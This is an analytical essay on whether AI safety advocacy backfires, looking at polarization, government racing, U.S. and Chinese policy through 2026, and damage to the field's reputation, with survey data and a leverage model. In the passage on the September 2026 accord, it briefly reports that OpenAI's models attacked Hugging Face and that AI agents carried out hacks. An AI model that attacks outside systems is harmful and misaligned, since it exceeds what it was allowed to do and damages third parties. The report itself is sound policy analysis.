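A survey experiment could give much better evidence about whether advocates have polarized AI politics. Researchers would show Republicans the same proposal, such as independent tests before release, in one of four versions. One version would name no sponsor, one would name a safety group and its funder, one would mention that AI companies are opposed, and one would mention that Trump is opposed. If support falls only when people learn about the safety group, the advocates' involvement is the cause, and if it falls only when they learn about Trump's view, the cause is party loyalty. If 79% of Republicans support the version without a sponsor, detecting a drop of five percentage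 points would take about 1,100 people per version, or roughly 4,500 in total, which a large funder could easily afford.

Voting records would show whether politicians behave the same way. State legislatures vote on many AI bills, and safety groups campaign for only a few of them. Researchers could compare how Republicans in the same legislature voted on those few bills and on others of similar strictness, before and after the campaigns began. If Republican support fell only for the bills that safety groups promoted, that would suggest a reaction against advocates, whereas a fall across all of them would suggest lobbying or party conflict.

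Lobbying reports and donation dates could help estimate how much the industry has contributed to polarization. If companies increase their spending after any bill that threatens their revenue, whoever wrote it, the threat of regulation drives that spending more than the movement's campaigns do.

The White House's change of tone on AI also makes it possible to test whether voters follow their party. In autumn 2026 Trump set up an AI task force and signed a voluntary accord with the leading companies. If surveys that re-interview the same people find that Republican support for AI rules rose soon afterwards and Democratic support did not, voters were probably following the president more than reacting to the movement.

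## Whether warnings lead governments to regulate or to race

In January 2025 Landau-Taylor predicted that if advocates convinced American officials that AI was the key to humanity's future and too dangerous to leave to private companies, the officials would develop it for the military rather than regulate it to a halt. He says the government has done the same with every powerful new technology that impressed it in the past hundred years. He expected researchers would move from company labs to military ones and keep talking about safety.

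Advocates such as the head of CeSIA, who want more meetings with policymakers, expect the policymakers they persuade to favor restraint. If Landau-Taylor is right, a meeting that persuades a policymaker could do more harm than one that fails to, and a leverage estimate that counts meetings as a benefit could have the wrong sign.

His historical rule is a little too strong. The United States gave up offensive biological weapons in 1969, though only after developing them for about 25 years.

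### Why one warning can have both effects

A government that believes AI will be powerful enough to cause a catastrophe has reason to be cautious, but also to build it first, especially if a rival seems likely to build it anyway.

A rough model shows how these two reasons compete. Suppose advanced AI has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe that costs 100 units, whoever builds it. If there is no catastrophe, letting a rival build it first costs *L* units. A government that races is sure to win. If it holds back, there is a probability *q* that the rival holds back too and nobody builds it. Holding back is then the better choice when

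*q* > *L*(1 − *p*) / (100*p* + *L*(1 − *p*))

When *p* is 10% and *L* is 50, a government should hold back only if it is at least 82% sure that its rival will too. A warning that doubles *p* lowers this threshold to 67%, while one that doubles *L* raises it to 90%. A warning that doubles both lowers it only to 80%, so the government has almost no new reason to hold back.

Some advocates avoid this problem by arguing that nobody could control a superintelligence, so nobody would benefit from building it first. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, summarizes this argument. A government that fully believed it would have no reason to race. Landau-Taylor worries that officials, like the entrepreneurs, will believe claims about AI's power more readily than claims about its danger.

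### Race rhetoric and *Situational Awareness*

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) examines the risks of talking about AI as a race as well as the risks of an actual race. These risks include encouraging developers to cut corners on safety and making conflict more likely. Talk can have these effects because governments act on what they believe about their rivals. Werner adds in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (2024) that an us-versus-them story wins government support for AI at home but gives China a reason to join the race.

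Leopold Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay, *Situational Awareness*, is the clearest case of a safety argument turning into an argument for racing. His writing had circulated among people working on AI safety before he joined OpenAI, according to Fortune (2025). In the essay, he calls controlling AI systems much smarter than people an unsolved problem and warns that failure could easily be catastrophic. But he thinks the problem is solvable. He also expects superintelligence to bring a decisive economic and military advantage, so he concludes that the free world has to win the race to build it. He expected the American government to have some kind of project of its own by 2027 or 2028.

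In the model's terms, Aschenbrenner accepts a substantial *p* but believes in an even larger *L* and a very small *q*. The forum post *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that great powers tend to fail against threats to all of humanity when they put national security first, and that Aschenbrenner neither properly considers a pause nor gives international cooperation enough of a chance.

The idea of a national project is older than the essay. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how the government could secure such a project, says that people in Silicon Valley had discussed it for years before Aschenbrenner made it mainstream. An official commission on relations with China has also recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials as early as 2017 that China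 had started such a project and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up, but one official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Governments, too, already saw AI as a race. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China announced the same year that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) counted more than a dozen governments with national AI initiatives by early 2019. The movement can't have started the race, although it may have made governments think more was at stake.

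### What experiments show

The most relevant experiment is one that Zhang and Dafoe describe in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019). All the American respondents first read that analysts believed an AI arms race with China was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

- A national security official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China.
- Elon Musk warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war.
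- Stephen Hawking gave a similar warning and appealed to the common good of humanity.

The Musk article caused a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI. The other two articles had little effect. This counts against the idea that warnings generally backfire, and it suggests that warning about the race itself is fairly safe. But the Musk article was about war, not losing control of AI. The official's article may also have had little effect because all the participants had just read about an arms race.

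Other evidence suggests that support for building AI weapons depends heavily on what people believe rivals are doing. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 39% of Americans supported developing AI weapons, but 53% did if another country was building them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons* (2025). *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries including the United States and China, found that people who see AI as a high risk are more likely to want it regulated. Advocates would hope for this, but it is only a correlation, and people who want regulation at home can also want their country to win the AI race.

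In *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a researcher asked 42 people from a LessWrong chat channel to estimate the chances of cooperation between the United States and China. About half first imagined being a president who learns of a Chinese breakthrough. The sample is far too small and unusual to support firm conclusions about governments.

None of these studies tested officials. A more useful experiment would randomly assign legislative staff to hear about AI's power, its dangers, both or neither, and then ask them to divide a fixed budget between building AI and controlling it. Landau-Taylor's prediction would fail if staff who heard both allocated no more to building AI than staff who heard neither.

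### What the American government did

Recent American policy contains examples of both racing and restraint, as well as decisions that had little to do with warnings:

| Event | Direction | Likely main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Controls on chip exports to China, October 2022 | Racing | Rivalry with China, and some officials' belief in AGI |
| Biden's AI safety order, October 2023 | Restraint | Concern about AI risks after ChatGPT |
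| Trump's repeal of that order, January 2025 | Racing | Opposition to regulation, industry lobbying |
| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Racing | Commercial and military rivalry with China |
| Order on testing advanced models, June 2026 | Mostly restraint | Fear of AI-enabled cyberattacks |
| White House accord with AI companies, September 2026 | Weak restraint | Hacks by AI agents, warnings from company leaders |
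| "Super Intelligence" task force, October 2026 | Mostly racing | Trump's wish to keep America's lead |

The Biden administration is the best test of the prediction because some of its officials believed the warnings. Transformer reports that after ChatGPT, important members of the administration worried that AGI would arrive soon and suddenly and give lasting dominance to the first country to have it. Work on the export controls had started earlier and involved Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford, and two other officials who later advised the White House. Open Philanthropy funded two policy institutes, CSET and RAND, that seem to have shaped the administration's thinking.

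This is good evidence that people from the movement contributed to AI race policy. Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy under its new name, so the article also criticises the publication's own backer. But many others supported such policies too. In 2021, a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had already called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment and five times as much Pentagon spending on AI.

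The policies also differ in form from what Landau-Taylor predicted, because neither export controls nor Biden's 2023 order put the military in charge of AI research. Export controls are meant to win a race by slowing the other side, and the order required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. The Pentagon's AI budget request more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, to $1.8 billion, but Matthews's forecast for 2026 implies that companies now spend about that much on AI infrastructure every day.

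### Racing without believing the warnings

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. His 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring a race for global dominance, and HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders* describes measures to promote American AI exports and build data centres faster. This looks like the government Landau-Taylor warned about, but its leading advisers had not accepted the movement's premise. Transformer quotes the adviser Sriram Krishnan calling the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks thought winning meant getting the world to run on American technology, and he preferred China to use American chips rather than develop its own. Someone who expected those chips to produce a decisive weapon would be unlikely to want to sell them to a rival.

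Companies had their own reasons to encourage a race. Mark Zuckerberg was already using Chinese competition as an argument against American regulation in 2018, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that a California safety bill would let China take the lead. One China specialist told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." Lobbying like this would probably have produced a policy of racing China even if no one had warned about superintelligence.

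The clearest reaction to the warnings themselves was rejection. On Saturday, September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and Altman publicly agreed. Two days later, Trump posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a "HOAX", as ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported. He argued that only China was happy about the campaign against AI, and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president.

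Basu (2026) explains in *I am the Hoax Buster* that AI already appealed to Trump as a race America was winning, with a booming stock market and enormous construction projects. The warnings gave him a familiar opponent, an expert class telling him no. They may have hardened his position, but he had favoured rapid development from the start. In the model's terms, he accepted a high *L* and set *p* close to zero.

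### From "hoax" to a voluntary accord

The White House had taken a small step towards oversight before those posts. Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which Trump signed on June 2, set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The period was 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement and refers to preserving "global AI dominance".

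The National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects sensitive American networks, decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. This makes sense for defence, but it also gives the government an early look at powerful hacking tools that it can use for other purposes. A safety measure can therefore also help a government to race. In the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocates praised the administration's efforts but objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access.

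On September 29, two weeks after calling the danger a hoax, Trump signed a one-page accord with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Its vague reference to future "laws or regulations" leaves room for tougher rules. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". That morning, he had vowed not to "stifle" the technology. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks treated the problem as solved.

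Warnings probably don't deserve most of the credit for the accord. People had warned about AI for years, but the accord followed a series of safety failures, including a July attack by OpenAI's models on the AI company Hugging Face. AI was also becoming a political liability before the midterm elections. The warnings may still have helped officials understand the incidents, since Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason to slow down. The effects of the warnings and the incidents are hard to separate, because people take a hack by AI agents much more seriously after someone has explained where it could lead.

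On the day of the accord, Trump also told federal agencies to replace "AI" with "Super Intelligence". Five days later he announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its purpose is to ensure that America "continues to lead the World" in the technology, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and, according to Carter's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (2026), Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

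This event fits Landau-Taylor's prediction best. The president now uses the movement's word for the technology, compares it favourably with the Industrial Revolution, and has put an intelligence chief in charge. But the task force coordinates policy and consults groups ranging from AI companies to churches. It does not build AI, and private companies were still doing frontier research at the end of 2026.

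### China's position

Whether holding back makes sense depends heavily on *q*, the chance that China would hold back too. Transformer notes that China's main AI strategy, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, although American officials often assume that China is racing towards AGI. The strategy concentrates on spreading AI through the economy. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI only cautiously, and the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power. Ó hÉigeartaigh, returning to the subject of his 2018 paper, calls the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" that could be self-fulfilling.

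He may be right about China's stated priorities, but a published plan would not reveal a secret programme. Several heads of Chinese AI companies say they want to build AGI. China's lower spending also partly reflects a shortage of advanced chips, which American export controls helped to cause, so it may not show that China is unwilling to race.

Still, *q* does not seem to be zero. *Enter the hoax buster* (Euronews, 2026) reports that China and the European Union were both calling for guardrails when Trump made his "hoax" posts. In February 2026, the United States and China endorsed a declaration on secure and trustworthy AI at a summit in New Delhi, though *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps* (Daily Sabah, 2026) found no concrete commitments in it. At the same summit, the American delegation promoted "the rejection of global governance" (*U.S. Promotes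 AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, White House, 2026).

Race talk can also lower *q* directly. At a meeting in Shanghai in 2025, a Chinese participant complained that the first line of Trump's Action Plan had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures. Transformer has since cited a Wall Street Journal report that the US and Chinese governments were considering official AI talks, with Bessent leading the American side. Bessent has written that the real threat to AI safety is letting any country other than the United States set the global standard.

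## Damage to the field's reputation

Officials and students act on a warning about AI only if they trust the people giving it, so damage to the field's reputation does practical harm. A legislator's office may stop returning a policy group's calls. A talented programmer may decide that AI safety is a cult and go to work on something else. A new warning may get less attention because people remember an earlier one that did not come true. Leverage estimates count the people a program reached but not those it put off, so they miss these losses.

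AI safety shares much of its reputation with effective altruism. Transformer points out that the two have donors, conferences and prominent people in common, and that the public's views of them are now very hard to separate. Most surveys on this subject asked about effective altruism, so they are only indirect evidence about AI safety's reputation.

### The FTX fraud

Sam Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, failed in November 2022 with less than $1 billion in liquid assets and $9 billion in liabilities, according to *FTX collapse*. The FTX Foundation had been a major funder of effective altruist projects, and FTX had also invested in Anthropic. The Week's *What crypto's collapse means for effective altruism and long-termism* traces Bankman-Fried's personal link to the movement to a visit to his university by William MacAskill, one of its leading philosophers. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of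 fraud a year after the collapse.

The fraud can't have lowered most Americans' opinion of effective altruism, because they had never heard of it. A 2023 YouGov poll suggested that 22% were familiar with it, but *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* shows that this figure is far too high, because many people tick any term whose words they recognise. In a later survey, 8% said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term researchers had made up. When researchers checked whether people understood the term "effective altruism", the share familiar with it fell to about 3%, or about 1% on a stricter test, with no sign of a dramatic increase after the fraud.

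The few people who know about effective altruism mostly like it. In early 2025, Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in the movement, surveyed about 5,600 American adults. Of those who had really heard of effective altruism, 65–70% had a positive view and 20–28% a negative one. People who had also heard of FTX rated the movement about a point lower than those who had not (4.4 against 5.6 under a strict test of awareness, and 4.5 against 5.5 under a looser one).

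The gap suggests that the scandal did harm, but people who follow financial news may differ in other ways too, and 1–2% of the sample is only about 55 to 110 people. The results also vary a lot between waves of the survey. In *Pulse 2024*, the previous wave, 38% of those who passed the strict test had a negative view.

Students noticed the FTX scandal slightly more than the general public did. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, a collection of survey results from June 2023, reports that 13 of 233 students who had heard of effective altruism mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried in interviews. One commenter replied that the interviewers had asked what effective altruism meant and where people had heard of it, which would miss anyone who thought less of it but didn't say so. Asking directly about concerns would have been a better test.

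The damage was much greater inside the movement. Of 951 members who rated their satisfaction before and after the collapse, 43% gave a lower score afterwards and 4% a higher one. More than 30% of those surveyed had substantially lost trust in the movement's leaders or public figures. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (2023) points out that 38% were less likely to associate with effective altruism because of the crisis, a result the original summary had left out.

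People's behaviour changed as well. The movement's newsletter went from gaining about 290 subscribers a month to losing about 150. New pledges to give away a tenth of one's income fell by about 70% from 2022 to 2023, and by September 2023 the movement's main donation platform had about 20% fewer donors than a year earlier.

Reputational damage can't explain all of the decline after FTX collapsed. FTX's money had disappeared, which left less to spend on outreach, and publicity for a book by MacAskill had raised interest in the months before the collapse. 80,000 Hours, which sends many people into AI safety, saw no large effect on its numbers. The AI safety field also kept growing, so effective altruism probably lost more recruits to the scandal than AI safety did. Some people may have stopped calling themselves effective altruists but continued the same work.

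Officials matter more to AI policy than newsletter readers do, but the evidence about their views is anecdotal. The June 2023 collection mentions claims that FTX had especially alarmed people who work in policy, though one of its authors guessed that policy staff overestimate how much outsiders care. A former Biden official told Politico that on the left in Washington "they think EAs are the devil", according to Transformer. David Sacks's attack on effective altruist billionaires shows that the effective altruist label was a liability on the right as well. Neither remark shows how much of the hostility came from FTX.

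### The removal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Two of the four directors behind the decision, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave, Altman returned within five days, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, it explained so little that many commentators described the dismissal as a coup by effective altruists who were afraid of AI. A law firm that reviewed the episode for OpenAI concluded in 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. If that is right, the movement took much of the blame for a dispute about Altman's honesty. But the directors needed to explain their reasons at the time if they wanted the public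 to believe them.

The general public probably didn't hold the episode against anyone. In Rethink Priorities' 2025 survey, only 18% of Americans had heard of Altman, and even fewer would have known who sat on OpenAI's board. Founders, investors and AI company staff followed it closely, so surveying them would be the right way to look for lasting damage. Opinion also didn't all move in one direction. At a protest in San Francisco in March 2026, one sign demanded a pause from anyone who wasn't "CONSISTENTLY CANDID", a phrase from the board's statement on firing Altman.

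### Tyler Cowen's obituary for the movement

The economist Tyler Cowen wrote that people would remember May 2024 as the month the AI safety movement died. His Bloomberg column, which also appeared as The Irish Times' *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (2024), gave several reasons:

- Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had published plans that offered AI research a lot of federal support and stressed keeping America's lead.
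- OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all just released better products, and competition was heating up.
- Stock markets were at record highs, which Cowen wouldn't expect if the end of the world were near.
- The economist Daron Acemoglu, who had signed the 2023 pause letter, now predicted that AI would have only modest effects on the economy.

Cowen was right that the movement was losing influence in 2024, but wrong that it was finished. California's governor vetoed the safety bill he had criticised, and Trump repealed Biden's safety order. But California, New York and Illinois then passed safety laws, and 99 senators voted against a ban on state AI laws. Cowen had expected the federal government to replace the states' rules with milder ones, but by December 2026 Congress had not done so. The new state laws were, however, weaker than the pre-release approval he had objected to.

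The column is also weak evidence that a bad reputation caused the loss of influence. Cowen didn't mention FTX or blame the OpenAI board. He pointed to rivalry with China and to companies with attractive products, both of which the movement would have faced even with a good reputation.

### Crying wolf

Critics also say that people who warn about AI keep making wrong predictions. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026), published on the conservative site Townhall, emphasizes Geoffrey Hinton's admission that he was mistaken about AI and jobs. Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who now warns about extinction, had expected AI to make radiologists obsolete.

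Some websites collect such failures. By September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five well-known predictions and marked four as missed. Besides Hinton's, the missed predictions were Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code that year, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) goes back to the 1950s. It includes a 1965 prediction by I. J. Good, who came up with the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which machines design ever better machines. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" before 2000.

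These lists can't show how often people who warn about AI are right. The Ledger picks the loudest predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme. Three of its four misses came from people who run AI companies and have products to sell. All four were about what AI would be able to do by a certain date, not whether it would cause a catastrophe.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), a broader review, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found the opposite error: most groups expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only the heads of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly. What they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

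Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He notes that progress has been 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers thought was wildly exaggerated.

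Todd co-founded 80,000 Hours and was partly grading himself, but he reports his misses in detail. The period he chose is a more serious limitation, because a review of years when AI sped up will favour people who expected rapid progress. Someone who predicted rapid progress in 1965 was wrong for decades. Still, anyone who ignored the aggressive forecasts of 2025 because of older failures ended up with a worse picture of 2026.

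Good forecasts of AI progress don't show that warnings of catastrophe are correct, and the absence of a catastrophe doesn't refute them. If one forecaster gives a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years and another gives 1%, a reader might consider each equally likely to be the better guide. After ten safe years, the reader should still give the more worried forecaster a 48% chance of having been the better guide. If that forecaster had said 90%, the chance would be only 9%. An advocate who says that disaster is nearly certain by some year therefore risks far more credibility than one who gives a modest probability.

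The field has had false alarms about danger, and audiences may not interpret them carefully. In 2019 OpenAI delayed releasing GPT-2 for fear that people would misuse it, and later said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay did little harm and may have been sensible given what OpenAI knew. But people who remember it as hype have a reason to dismiss the next warning, and a probability given deep in a blog post won't change their minds.

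### The charge of distraction

Researchers who study AI's effects on people today, such as discrimination and poor working conditions, have often been the movement's harshest academic critics. Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, argued in Wired in November 2022 that effective altruism was promoting a dangerous brand of AI safety. She objected that rich donors were paying people to worry about a hypothetical superintelligence, and in some cases to build it, while existing systems were hurting people.

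Müller and Spielkamp make a more detailed case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates automated decisions. They take long-term risks seriously but object to multiplying even a 1% chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future people. The result, they argue, outweighs any harm to people alive now, such as discrimination or human rights violations, however certain that harm is. They add that worrying about extinction is convenient for AI companies because it doesn't threaten their current business.

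*Big bang, low bar* quotes a similar complaint from the editors of *Nature* in 2023: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Young researchers have a reason to avoid the subject when a leading science journal takes that position.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and finds gaps between them. For example, critics say that talk of extinction increased hype and investment, but ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the talk. Even if the talk added to the hype, it wouldn't follow that present harms got less attention.

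Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the last step directly. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all in the United States except 1,500 in Britain. One group read five news headlines and opening lines about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style the same across groups.

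Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, and how large the impact would be. The effects of the existential headlines, compared with reading nothing, were as follows:

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 |
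| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 (borderline) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 (not significant) |

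The significance labels are adjusted for the large number of hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. Only one result suggested distraction, the fall of 0.42 in the second study, and it did not appear in the larger third study. If anything, frightening headlines made people slightly more worried about AI's harms in general. Participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

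*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats Hoes's experiments as settling the matter. It points out that Hoes referred to "sci-fi doom" when announcing the results, so any bias she had probably ran against the movement. The experiments are good evidence about ordinary readers. But participants could rate every harm highly, whereas a legislator with one hearing to schedule, or a foundation with one grant to make, has to choose. Five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

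The evidence that concern about extinction has distracted institutions from other AI issues is mixed. Müller and Spielkamp cite the $336 million that Open Philanthropy had spent on AI safety, and a technology fellow it placed in 2022 with Senator Martin Heinrich, who was later one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows influence, but the spending drew money away from AI ethics only if ethics groups would otherwise have received it. Open Philanthropy would more likely have spent it on its other causes, such as global health. CeSIA also found that fewer than 1% of submissions to a United Nations consultation describe a threat to humanity's existence, so extinction can hardly have crowded out everything else.

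The charge can do damage even if it is mostly wrong. Ethics researchers and safety advocates both want outsiders to have more control over AI companies, so they could be useful allies. Müller and Spielkamp write that genuine dialogue is impossible as long as the movement's methods of calculation dominate. Some insiders accept part of the criticism. In a survey of 17 prominent safety experts about the community's mistakes, the main complaints were overly theoretical arguments and insularity, according to Transformer.

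### The attack on Altman's home

Early on April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters and reportedly found a document in his backpack listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about existential risk from AI. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, according to OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). In July, a judge set a date for a preliminary hearing, and new details emerged about his mental health, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

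Two days after the first attack, someone fired a gun at Sam Altman's house. *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the authorities attributed only the first attack to hatred of AI. The two people arrested over the shooting reportedly had no connection to the first suspect.

The movement's groups responded to the attack on Sam Altman's home within days. The head of the Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). The suspect had belonged to PauseAI's public chat server. In its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026), PauseAI condemned all violence and said he had joined the server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages. PauseAI said that none of them explicitly called for violence, though moderators had flagged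 one as ambiguous, according to Fortune's *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (2026).

The AI Daily Brief quotes a critic who complained that people worried about extinction mostly condemn violence because it doesn't work, which is different from not wanting it. Nate Soares, for instance, had argued that killing for a cause makes leaders who support that cause feel like cowards giving in to terrorists. This argument may persuade someone considering violence more than a moral one would, but it sounds cold to other people. PauseAI's statement, by contrast, called violence "antithetical to everything we stand for".

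Careless language had already caused trouble for the movement. The Center for AI Safety parted with John Sherman, its new director of public engagement, about two weeks after hiring him. Clips had surfaced of a podcast in which he said people should respond to the AI race by going to AI labs around the country to "burn them down". Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down.

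Many people outside the movement were much less upset about the attack. Transformer describes Reddit and Instagram users joking about it and offering to pay the suspect's bail. These comments don't measure public opinion, but they suggest that the attack hurt advocates' reputation most among officials and company staff.

### Whether radicals hurt moderates

Research on other movements suggests that extreme tactics hurt the people who use them and can help their more moderate allies. In *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff ran six experiments and found that people supported a movement less when it used more extreme protest. In 2022 Simpson, Willer and Feinberg ran two online experiments on animal rights and climate campaigns with 2,772 people. Participants supported a moderate group more when another group in the same movement used radical tactics, such as destroying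 property. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. The radical tactics made the moderate group look more reasonable by comparison.

A study of a real protest had a similar result. Ostarek and colleagues surveyed the same people in Britain before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London in November 2022. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from about 50% to 53%. The increase was small, and the study had no comparison group, so other events that month could have contributed to it. But people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth.

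These results apply better to disruptive protest by PauseAI than to the attack on Altman, because blocking a road is very different from attempted murder and the suspect doesn't seem to have acted for any organisation. Participants in the experiments also knew which group had done what. PauseAI looks moderate compared with a man with a Molotov cocktail and radical compared with a think tank, but people who call all three "doomers" may not notice the difference. Anton Leicht expects this kind of confusion.

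Support for AI safety rules has not visibly collapsed so far. Surveys published after the attack still found strong support from both parties, and in September the White House signed its accord with the leading companies. In a more direct test, people would read about the attack, a peaceful PauseAI protest, or neither, and then respond to the same proposal from a policy group. Testing legislative staff as well as the public would show whether the people who decide on AI laws react differently.

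## How the missing costs change a leverage estimate

A leverage estimate that allows for harm needs two numbers that most published estimates leave out, the harm done by each kind of work:

net leverage = (*Ba* − *Ha*) / (*Bd* − *Hd*)

*Ba* and *Ha* are the benefit and expected harm per dollar of advocacy or field-building, and *Bd* and *Hd* are the same quantities for direct research. Expected harm is the chance of a harm multiplied by its size. Leaving out both harms sets them to zero.

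### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose advocacy does 5 units of good per dollar, direct research does 1, and research does no harm. The usual estimate would give advocacy a leverage of 5. If there is also a 10% chance that advocacy backfires and does 30 units of harm per dollar, the expected harm is 3 units and net leverage falls to 2. With an expected harm of 4, advocacy would do no more net good than research, and with an expected harm of 5, its net benefit would be zero.

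Net leverage for other chances and sizes of backfire is as follows:

| Chance of a backfire | Cost of 10 units | Cost of 30 units | Cost of 50 units | Cost of 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9 | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 5% | 4.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 10% | 4 | 2 | 0 | −5 |
| 20% | 3 | −1 | −5 | −15 |

If a backfire does 30 units of harm, leverage is 2 when the chance of a backfire is 10%, 1 when it is about 13%, and 0 when it is about 17%. Nobody can reliably tell a 10% risk of political backlash from a 17% one, so a funder who expects harms of this size can't be confident that advocacy beats research. A backfire with a 1% chance would have to do 400 units of harm, 80 times the benefit, to reduce leverage to 1. The charge about AI companies involves roughly this kind of unlikely but very large harm, since very few grants help to start one.

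The example assumes that research does no harm, which the history of RLHF suggests is generous. *Quotes*, Anthony DiGiovanni's collection of recent remarks on how AI safety work can backfire, includes an interview with Holden Karnofsky, the former head of Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky imagines alignment research that excites people so much that they drop another approach that would have worked. In the same collection, the writer Wei Dai argues that solving safety problems company leaders already understand can be harmful. Leaders are unlikely to deploy a system while those problems remain unsolved, so solving them brings deployment forward and leaves less time to work on problems the leaders have missed.

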